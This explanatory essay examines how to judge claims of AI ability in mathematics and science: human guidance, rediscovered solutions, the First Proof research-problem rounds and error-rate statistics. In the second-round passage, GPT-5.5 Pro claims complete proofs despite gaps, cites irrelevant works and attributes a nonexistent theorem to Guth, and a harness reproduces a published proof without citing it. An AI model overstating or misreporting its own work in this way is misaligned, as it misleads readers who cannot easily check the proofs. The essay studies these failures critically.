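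Independent profiles also depend on the choice of benchmarks. OpenAI's table uses a version of Artificial Analysis's general index in which Astra scores 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scores 65.7. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis had the two models tied at 53. Both scores had fallen sharply, which suggests that Artificial Analysis had changed the index.

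## Human help, earlier solutions and right answers reached wrongly

A correct solution can mislead readers about what the model did, even when it is published with an honest count of failures. A person may have supplied the decisive idea, someone may have published the solution years earlier, or the model may have reached the right answer without good grounds. The success is real in all these cases, but it is evidence of a different ability from the one most readers would assume.

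### How much an expert can add

Experts can help a model in ways that an announcement may easily omit. They choose a problem that suits it, tell it which approaches are hopeless, ask it to try again when an answer is wrong, and repair the final write-up. Even asking it to try again helps a lot, because if the expert can recognise a correct answer, the model's chance of success becomes pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. With five independent attempts, a 30% chance of success on each becomes an 83% chance overall, even if the expert only rejects wrong answers and contributes no mathematics.

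*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), a collection of case studies, contains an unusually clear example of human help. The physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation that describes waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, the model wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. Lupsasca then started a new conversation and first asked about a simpler version of the equation, without the black hole, which the model solved in ten minutes. When Lupsasca repeated the original question, the model answered correctly after 18 minutes.

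Lupsasca had recently found these symmetries, so he knew that the first answer was wrong and that a simpler problem shared the same structure. A physicist without that knowledge might have accepted the first answer. Lupsasca concluded that the warm-up mattered. That is plausible, but one failure without it and one success with it could also be luck. If the model had a 50% chance of success with or without the warm-up, this pattern would occur a quarter of the time. Asking the original question in ten fresh conversations would have been a better test.

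### The Riemann hypothesis proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The proof is correct. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), separately written tools matched the proof's conclusion to the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library, and several checking programs accepted the proof.

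The result also avoids one of the selection problems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky conceded that people could reasonably ask whether AI's earlier successes were on famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign.

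It is harder to tell from the proof what Claude can do alone, because a Lean file does not record who had which idea. Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge initially released a statement and millions of lines of Lean but no paper. The statement is therefore the main evidence about who did what.

In it, Alpöge describes starting from two different ideas that worked together in a simplified "toy setting", and guiding the search to a situation in the real problem where they might work together again. Claude then contributed more and more, and it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge's example is a step that uses a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested the chain's length, and Alpöge expected the suggestion to make fellow mathematicians "fall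 out of their chairs".

By this account, Alpöge chose the direction and Claude did much of the hardest work. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) goes further, arguing that the solution required extensive human guidance and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found it alone. But Alpöge's statement only establishes that Claude received guidance, not that it would have failed without it.

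A little evidence supports Marcus. In August 2026 Anthropic published a lesser result about the zeta function, which it described as the "unintended byproduct" of a request to resolve the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude had failed to resolve it. Alpöge's guidance would be the obvious explanation for the different outcome in November if nothing else had changed, but Claude itself may have improved in the meantime. At least one ingredient was also probably unavailable in August, because the timeline in Alpöge's statement begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October.

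A full transcript would show who proposed each idea, which approaches Alpöge rejected, and how often Claude had to start again. Anthropic published something close to this for the August result. *How the two-thirds argument was found* is Claude's account of two of its research runs and the wider campaign. It includes an overview of 60 launches, which Claude rewrote from the logs without human editing. The account is weaker evidence than the raw logs would be, as is the narration that OpenAI released with its ten August results.

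Even a complete transcript would not show whether the help was necessary. To find out, someone would have to run the same model several times from the same starting material without the expert's prompts. For the Riemann hypothesis, this test will be harder to do with later models because the proof is now public.

### Ten Erdős problems in October 2025

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought problem 339 in Bloom's catalogue looked too easy to be open. Sawhney asked ChatGPT, which found a published solution. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

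Sellke accurately announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Fortune, 2025), because GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post.

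"Found" can mean either located or worked out, and The Decoder noted that Weil's wording made it sound as though GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself. The more serious error was to call the problems "previously unsolved" because a website listed them as open, which doesn't establish that no one had solved them.

GPT-5's actual contribution was still useful. A paper can solve an Erdős problem without mentioning Erdős, and it may use another field's vocabulary, so a keyword search will often miss it. Google's Gemini, for example, found an unintended solution to problem 1089 in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper. Finding such a paper can save a mathematician months of work on a problem that is already solved.

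But a literature search can only succeed if a solution already exists, so ten such successes are good evidence that GPT-5 will find other forgotten papers and almost no evidence that it can solve a problem nobody has solved. OpenAI made this distinction itself a month later in case studies by Bubeck and colleagues, including Weil, which put some of the work on Erdős problems in a chapter on literature search and the rest in a chapter on new results.

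### Between copying and inventing

Many results lie between a literature search and an original proof. The simplest case is a model that returns a published proof and names the source. If it gives the same proof without the source, readers can't tell whether it memorised the argument or worked it out independently, as with the three proofs by Aletheia that people later found in the literature.

A model can also adapt an argument it has been given. Bubeck tested this with a paper on gradient descent, the standard method of minimising a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper is about how large the steps can be without any step reducing the function by more than the previous one did. Its first version contained a proof that steps up to 1/*L* meet this condition, where *L* is an upper limit on how quickly the function's slope can change. The second version raised the bound to 1.75/*L*,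 the best possible value.

Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for an improvement. In under 18 minutes the model proved that steps up to 1.5/*L* are safe. Bubeck checked the proof and found it quite different from the one in the second version and closer to a standard variant of the first. He estimated that some experts could have done the same in hours and most in a few days. The model did extend a known argument, but its result was weaker than the one in the second version.

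Further along the range, a model combines theorems that nobody had put together before, or introduces an idea that is not in the literature. Scientific American reported that AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of this help was literature search, though in many cases models had pieced together existing theorems. In at least two cases, a model had produced an original proof with little human input. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture three months later was a far stronger example than either.

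To place a result on this range, someone who knows the field must search the literature and record what they searched and when. The date matters because a paper published after the model's run cannot have been the model's source. Bubeck also chose a paper too recent to be in GPT-5's training data and read the model's reasoning traces to make sure it had not searched the web.

Even a search that finds no earlier solution can't quite prove that a result is new. First Proof's organisers tried their problems on language models beforehand to check that no answers were in the training data. A partial proof of one problem still turned up in an archived copy of the personal website of Martin Hairer, the Fields medallist who had contributed that problem.

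### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

Unpublished work is even harder to rule out. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of a known enzyme, a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

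Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, gathered more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Laboratory tests then showed that infected bacteria copy the array of DNA repeats into short RNA molecules, which suggests that the repeats have a function. That function is unknown, and nobody has shown that the system can edit genes.

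Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published any of this work, but Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding", and told the New York Times he was concerned that his information had been used to train later models.

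According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system. It also said that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and says he cannot demonstrate it. He thinks it more plausible that the search drew on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests.

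Much of what the two sides say is compatible. Mestre's team may well have seen the pattern first, and Anthropic may still be right that nobody had published it. If Mestre's drafts played no part in Claude's result, then Claude rediscovered the pattern independently, which is about as good evidence of its ability as a first discovery would have been. Mestre's priority would then matter mainly for scientific credit. If the drafts were in the training data, the result would be much weaker evidence, but neither side has published anything to show that they were.

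Anthropic's documents differ on how much humans directed the work. The announcement limits the scientists' involvement to the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report says that the search ran "without human intervention", but then describes a second phase in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The claim of autonomy may therefore hold for the search that flagged the pattern, but not for everything that followed. How autonomous the search itself was depends heavily on the prompt, because an instruction to look for repeats beside this type of enzyme would have given away far more than an instruction to look for anything unusual.

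Some biologists also objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post arguing that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, telling CNN that an agent had taken a broad direction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. That narrower description has decent support, and the ability would be notable even if the system turned out to have no use.

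The original prompt and the agents' complete logs would show how much direction Claude received, and Mestre's dated drafts could establish who saw the pattern first. The earlier work was never published, so a literature search cannot settle whether the training data included it. Someone independent would have to search the training data.

### Right answers without good grounds

Many benchmarks score only the final answer, because a program can check it instantly. For example, every answer on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A model that works out a few small cases and guesses that the pattern continues gets the same mark as one that proves that it does.

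In *Proof or Bluff?* (spring 2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues tested how much this matters. They gave leading reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and had experts grade the arguments. Most of the models scored below 5%, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 25%, even though such models were already doing well on competitions that require only a numerical answer.

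Those scores were soon out of date. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs for five of the six problems, and by late 2026 models had helped to prove some of the hardest conjectures in mathematics. The lesson about grading still holds: graders had to read the proofs to discover that a high score on final answers did not predict a high score on proofs.

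Lean now automates much of this reading in mathematics, but most other fields have nothing like it. *FinRCA-Bench* (Ghawate, 2026) measures the problem in accounting, using 2,250 synthetic cases, some with a planted fault and some without. For each case, a system must choose one of 16 labels to explain why a payment does not match the company's other records or to report that nothing is wrong. Each case also has a hidden list of the records needed to establish the answer, so the benchmark can score the evidence separately from the label.

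The best retrieval method followed links already recorded in the company's data, such as those between payments and invoices, and passed what it found to a language model. The model chose the correct label in 72% of the test cases, but 254 of its correct labels came without all the required records. The published percentages are consistent with 318 correct labels in 439 test cases, which would mean that about four fifths of the correct labels lacked some of the required records. Under a stricter standard that also covers evidence of absence, such as a missing bank entry, 311 of 437 cases had a correct label but inadequate evidence.

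The model may have reasoned well in some of these 254 cases. On average the system retrieved 78% of the required records, and an accountant can often diagnose a fault correctly with one document missing. Ghawate's framework includes a further test of whether the cited records support the model's explanation, but the study did not grade it. The figures therefore count answers with incomplete evidence, an unknown share of which also rest on faulty reasoning.

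In the same study, a conventional machine-learning classifier got 95% of the labels right using structured features, without having to find its own evidence, which shows how easily a label can be right without an investigation. That may be enough for sorting cases into queues, but an auditor who has to justify a correction needs the documents, and would be better served by a system that is right less often but can show the evidence for its answers.

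To grade the reasoning, accountants would have to read a random sample of the explanations, including those with correct labels, and check each step against the cited records. The testers could also remove a decisive record and run the case again. If the model gives the same diagnosis with the same confidence, it probably wasn't relying on that record.

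## Testing on problems fixed in advance: the three First Proof rounds

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, gradually took over from the AI companies the work of choosing the problems, running the models and grading the answers. The first round, in February 2026, was an informal exercise that anyone could join. By June the organisers were running the AI systems themselves, and referees were grading the answers without knowing which system had written them. In October the organisers added a penalty for wrong answers.

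In every round, the problems came from mathematicians who had solved them in their own research but had not yet published the solutions. Each problem therefore had a known proof of limited length that a model was unlikely to have seen. The partial proof on Hairer's archived website shows that this precaution can fail.

### Round one: an open call without grades

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions and kept their own answers encrypted until 13 February. Their proofs were about five pages or shorter. Most of the questions were lemmas from larger works, and many would not have merited a paper of their own. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system. The organisers asked for complete transcripts but did not enforce this, set no grading scheme, and warned readers not to treat the ten questions as a benchmark.

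They had already tried many of the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, with one attempt each and no follow-up prompts. According to The Sociable, the models confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up under expert review.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and published every attempt. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company judged that at least five attempts (problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) had a high chance of being correct, and said that several others were still under review. It had expected its answer to problem 2 to be correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

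OpenAI disclosed the full set of problems it attempted, but its test conditions were loose. The model was still in training. It solved problems 9 and 10 first and others later in training, so the five likely correct solutions came from more than one version. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. They also asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like".

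Its score of five out of ten is therefore closer to a pass@k result, with people choosing the best answer, than to the two out of ten that public models scored with one attempt each. The model was probably better too, but we can't tell by how much from these two scores. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos reported in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that AI had solved two of the problems for them, subject to an audit, and also stressed that one prompt isn't enough.

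### Round two: four systems and 30 referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure. Each system received ten new problems in a single file and had 24 hours, without human contact, to return a solution of up to 12 pages for each. Only publicly available models, or harnesses built on them, could enter.

Four systems took part. GPT-5.5 Pro was used directly, with a single prompt that OpenAI supplied. The other three were harnesses. ProofCouncil, from a team mainly at ETH Zurich, and Moonshot, from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), were built mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

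The organisers gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and assigned each one to two or three experts in its field. The referees gave most weight to correctness and chose among four grades:

- *Essentially flawless*: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- *Minor revisions*: there are a few errors that are easy to correct.
- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but carrying it out properly would take significant work.
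- *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable.

The first two grades counted as passes. Referees graded a solution with a gap as needing only minor revisions if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the gap without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution got at least that grade, however bad its writing or citations. The editors then settled on one verdict per solution.

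| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | about $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed (44%). Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, but no system passed on more than six.

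ProofCouncil has only nine results because repeated errors from OpenAI's servers prevented it from answering problem 6. GPT-5.5 Pro solved that problem by itself on a separate retry, so the organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. Princeton's team reported that technical faults had corrupted at least four of its system's calls to the model. Such cases are poor evidence about a system's mathematical ability, though someone who needs an answer quickly would still count them as failures.

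Moonshot cost 41 times as much as GPT-5.5 Pro and passed the same number of problems. ProofCouncil spent about $1,945, or 61% of its total cost, on the three problems where its solutions failed. GPT-5.5 Pro spent about as much on its five failures as on its five successes. If the organisers had reported only the cost of the successes, as OpenAI did in August, they would have left out about half of GPT-5.5 Pro's cost and most of ProofCouncil's.

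Before the test, the contributors also wrote down how novel and difficult they thought their problems were, so nobody could decide afterwards that the unsolved ones had been the hardest. Their estimates were a poor guide to what AI could do. Problem 6, about lattices built from trees, had taken two mathematicians four to five months of serious effort, but GPT-5.5 Pro solved it for $11. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry, which had taken Larry Guth of MIT about two weeks of part-time work.

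Similarity to published work may explain more. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a related theorem. Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had predicted that someone who knew that proof could solve it fairly quickly, but that others might need years. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems were further from the existing literature and not necessarily harder, according to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of Nature's coverage.

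### What the referees found in the proofs

The referees repeatedly saw solutions that covered routine steps in meticulous detail and rushed through the hard ones. GPT-5.5 Pro's solution to problem 8 covered the easy material at length but gave the crucial step only one vague paragraph. That paragraph presented the step as a consequence of standard arguments and cited several important works that were irrelevant to it.

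It did worse on problem 4, where it quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, attributed that theorem to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such statement, and deduced the result in a few easy steps. On problem 5 it claimed a complete proof but treated a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. This difference was the main difficulty of the problem, and the organisers noted that a non-expert would struggle to spot the error.

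Even correct solutions had serious citation problems. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 2 followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places and reused its labels, but did not cite it. The answer still passed because the mathematics was right, although a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for the same thing.

One of the best solutions was ProofCouncil's for problem 5. It used a new argument to prove a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the human proof did, and all three referees called it essentially flawless.

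A less thorough grading method could easily have missed the worst of these faults. Abouzaid, quoted by Harvard FAS, named "how hard it is to check these solutions" as one of the round's main findings. Using another model as the grader can inflate scores. *QEDBench* (2026), a study of AI judges on university-level proofs, found that several models marked too generously, the worst by up to 0.36 on average. On the same scale, human graders gave the best model's proofs an average of 0.91.

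### Round three: nine out of ten

For the third round, the organisers accepted problems with proofs of up to 12 pages, up from eight in June. They tested five systems between 2 and 5 October, and about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the systems and their models. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores for the two lower-ranked closed systems and the information on web search. That paper is about Ansatz, a harness that its developers also tried on these problems.

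| System | Main model | Correct | Web search | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with others | 9 | Yes | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | Yes | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | Yes | Not given |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | No | Not given |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 | No | About $2,000 |

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Every solution Humanize submitted contained major errors, and the referees found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025.

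MerLean used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did by itself, so a harness doesn't always help. Siege's score is weak evidence about Anthropic's best models, because Siege used Opus 5.5 without web search, whereas ProofCouncil could also use the stronger Claude Fable 5.1.

Citations had improved since June but were still a weakness. The referees judged them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers, including some correct proofs, also received a negative average score for exposition.

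First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous round. ProofCouncil's official total rose by three, from six to nine, so its gain is two only if problem 6 counts as solved in June. These gains are only a rough measure of progress because the problems were new and the scoring had changed.

### How negative scores change the incentive to answer

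In June, a system lost nothing by submitting a wrong proof. On problem 5, for example, the systems from UCLA and Princeton admitted gaps in their arguments, while GPT-5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof. All three failed and received the same grade, although GPT-5.5 Pro's false claim was by far the most likely to mislead a reader.

In October, the referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a problem that a system declined to answer scored zero. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. Suppose, for simplicity, that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A system with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 from answering, so answering is worthwhile only if *p* is above 50%. Without a penalty, it is worthwhile whenever *p* is above zero. More generally, if a wrong answer loses *c* points, the break-even probability is *c*/(1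 + *c*), so a three-point penalty would raise it to 75%.

A system might have a 90% chance of solving each of five problems and a 20% chance of solving each of five others. If it answers all ten, it will average 5.5 correct answers and a score of 1.0. If it answers only the first five, it will average 4.5 correct answers and a score of 4.0. But to benefit from the rule, the system has to identify which five problems it is likely to solve. If it could estimate only its average chance of 55%, it would answer all ten.

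Siege was the only system that declined any problems. It submitted five solutions, of which three counted as correct. If it had any ability to tell which problems suited it, its chances on the other five were probably below 60%, so declining them was reasonable. But its judgement was far from perfect, since a mathematician would have found 40% of its submitted solutions inadequate, compared with 30% of Astra's, even though Astra answered every problem.

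The penalty also works only if people pay attention to the penalised score. First Proof's own headline gives the number of correct answers, which submitting more answers can raise but never lower. A company that mainly wants a good headline therefore still has an incentive to submit doubtful proofs.

### What ten chosen problems can represent

Each round has only ten problems, so one problem changes a score by ten percentage points, and even a score of nine out of ten is consistent with a fairly wide range of plausible success rates. The referees graded only one solution per problem from each system, so nobody knows whether Astra would solve the same seven problems again. Another run would cost about $36, but referees would have to grade ten more solutions.

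The choice of problems also affects the results. In the second round, the organisers first tested candidate problems on several public models, including GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. None of these models solved any of the remaining ten problems.

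This screening lowers the scores. If ProofCouncil had solved both of the discarded problems, its success rate would have been eight out of 12, or 67%, instead of 60%. The effect may be larger, because the organisers had asked from the start for problems that need a nonstandard insight. However, GPT-5.5 Pro later passed five problems that GPT-5.5 had failed to solve within 30 minutes, so the screening did not leave only problems that were far out of reach.

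All the problems were also well-defined questions that people already knew how to answer. Some included the answer in their wording, such as "Prove that √3 is the infimum". When the question left the answer open, a system could waste effort trying to prove something false, as Princeton's did on problems 1 and 8. Real open problems are harder because the answer is unknown, and often for other reasons too. A pre-release version of Astra officially solved only two of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. The organisers also say they have no concrete way yet to test whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures or useful definitions, which they consider at least as important as proofs.

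A random sample would represent ordinary research better. For *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) drew 200 papers at random from recent preprints that contained open conjectures and took one conjecture from each. GPT models proposed a proof or counterexample for 125 of the 200, and 84% of these passed a check by another instance of the same model. But no expert refereed them, and some relied on careless wording in the conjecture. For example, a model refuted a number theory conjecture with the trivial group, which has only one element. First Proof needed about 100 referee recommendations for its 39 solutions in June, so grading the 125 at that rate would take more than 300.

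Outsiders can reuse First Proof's problems after each round, but then the controls no longer apply. In September, Ansatz's developers ran their harness on the ten June problems without web access. It solved eight in its first run. They then let it continue on the other two without the original time limit. It solved one of them, and they counted its partial answer to the other as a tenth pass. Accepting the partial answer was defensible, since ProofCouncil had passed on the same problem with a partial answer. But a language model did the grading, and the second run on that problem alone took about 27 hours, whereas the systems tested in June had 24 hours for all ten.

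### Strong results under controlled conditions

The June results disappointed some observers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* called the models useful but deeply flawed assistants, and Nature reported that they fell short of top mathematicians.

Four months later, the organisers again chose the problems and ran the systems, and mathematicians again graded the answers blind. A publicly available model solved seven of the ten research problems on its first attempt, and each of the ten was solved by at least one system. OpenAI could not pick favourable problems, discard failures or guide the model towards a proof. The result therefore makes the company's announcements of that year more believable, although the unreleased model behind its October papers was not eligible for the test.

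## Measuring an error rate: sampling, uncertainty and faulty answer keys

First Proof's ten problems per round are too few for a precise error rate, and they aren't a random sample. To measure how often a model fails at a particular kind of work, testers need a large enough random sample of tasks and a reliable answer key.

Suppose an insurer is considering a model for assessing storm-damage claims. It can measure the model's error rate as follows:

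1. Define the population of tasks, for example all storm claims from the past two years. Otherwise the testers can decide afterwards that the claims the model got wrong were not the kind they meant.
2. Draw a random sample from that population. This stops anyone from favouring claims that look easy for the model.
3. Fix the grading rule, the budget and the number of attempts before running anything. Otherwise testers can accept near misses as successes, or keep trying until the score looks good.
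4. Grade the answers without knowing which system produced them, so that a grader's expectations cannot change the standard of success.
5. Count refusals, crashes and timeouts as failures, or at least report them. Leaving them out removes tasks from the denominator because of how they turned out.
6. Publish every result, including those of models and settings that did badly. This removes the reporting bias that Tao described.

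Preregistration means writing such decisions down before collecting data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, considers this best practice for AI tests. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends drafting even the report of the results before the testers get access to the model.

Testers usually have to try out prompts and settings first, and the same guidance calls doing this on the tasks that produce the final score "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a rule of thumb, it suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, then 70 to 80% of the rest for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test. With 400 claims, that would leave only about 80 to 120 for the final test. An insurer with thousands of old claims could instead draw a second sample for tuning.

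A score can change a lot depending on how missing answers are counted. If a model gets 70 of 100 tasks right and ten wrong, and runs out of time on the other 20, its success rate is 70% when timeouts count as failures. Dropping the timeouts would raise it to 88%, and the dropped tasks would probably be the hardest, since hard tasks take longer. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test built from Taiwanese examinations, one model scored 43 to 50% on a group of law subjects. The grading program found an answer in only 64 to 75% of the model's responses in those subjects, because the model often used up its budget without settling on one.

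Knowing why an answer is missing can still be useful. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-analysis of a test of school mathematics, reports its results both with and without cases in which the model's code crashed. Only two models showed different statistically significant effects when these cases were excluded. Reporting both versions is a good solution when people disagree about what should count as a reasoning error.

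### What a small sample can show

If a model gets *x* of *n* randomly drawn tasks right, its observed success rate is *p̂* = *x*/*n*. When the true rate is *p*, the observed rate has a standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, contains every value of *p* that is within *z* standard errors of the observed rate. Solving for *p* gives

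(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *z* = 1.96 this is a 95% interval, which means that if many testers each drew their own sample, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The best system in First Proof's October round had nine successes out of ten, for which the interval is 60% to 98%. With 90 out of 100 it would be 83% to 94%, and with 900 out of 1,000 it would be 88% to 92%. The more familiar formula, *p̂* ± 1.96√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), gives similar results for large samples but can fail badly for small ones. For nine out of ten, it gives 71% to 109%.

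GPT-6 Astra's official score of two out of 68 on FrontierMath Erdős gives an interval of about 1% to 10%. This interval does not apply to open Erdős problems in general, because Adamczewski and Bloom deliberately used hard ones, and Astra's rate on the others is probably higher. It is at best a rough guide to how Astra would do on another set that Bloom chose in the same way. A sample of 10,000 hand-picked tasks would give a very narrow interval, but that interval could still be far from the rate for all tasks.

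A model that makes no errors in a test may still have an appreciable error rate. If its true error rate is *p*, it completes *n* tasks without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 tasks without a failure, the error rate could still be close to 1%, since a model that fails once in a hundred tasks has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. A single failure in 300 raises the 95% upper limit to about 1.6%. An insurer that wants to show that a model makes less than one error per thousand claims would need about 3,000 claims without a mistake.

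### Related questions and paired comparisons

These formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but many tests contain groups of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in several languages, making 2,500 questions in total. A model that misunderstands a problem in English may well misunderstand it in French too, so the 2,500 questions contain less information than 2,500 independent questions would.

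The remedy is a clustered standard error. If *s*ᵢ is the score on question *i* and *s̄* is the average score, then

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*),

where the sum covers all pairs of different questions in the same group, counting each pair in both orders. When a model tends to get a group all right or all wrong, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. On data from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The 2,500 questions were therefore worth only about 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

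Repeated attempts at the same task also form a group. Running a model three times on each of 100 claims does not produce 300 independent results, and neither does sampling 300 claims from the same two storms. Treating such results as independent seems to be a common mistake. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical test pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a supposed 95% interval will contain the true value only about two thirds of the time.

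Testers who compare two models should give both the same questions and analyse the difference on each question. Suppose model A gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 880. Treating the two scores as separate samples gives a difference of 2.0 points with a standard error of 1.4, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the models probably agree on most questions. If only A is right on 35 questions and only B on 15, the standard error of the difference is 0.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4. The paired analysis is more precise because questions that both models get right or both get wrong no longer add noise, and it shows that A is probably better.

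Miller illustrates the consequences with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought leads on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and Galleon on the third, by 2.5. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant, though a reader who counted wins would choose Dreadnought.

Under Miller's assumptions, detecting a three-point difference 80% of the time takes about 1,000 questions. Many tests of hard reasoning are far smaller. GPT-5 Pro once set a record on FrontierMath Tier 4 by solving one more of the 48 problems than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI rightly said this lead was not significant.

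If more questions are not available, more attempts at each can help, because they average out random variation between runs. In another of Miller's examples, making ten attempts instead of one at each of 198 questions reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, and further attempts cannot remove it. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since this changes the model's behaviour and can make the average score less precise.

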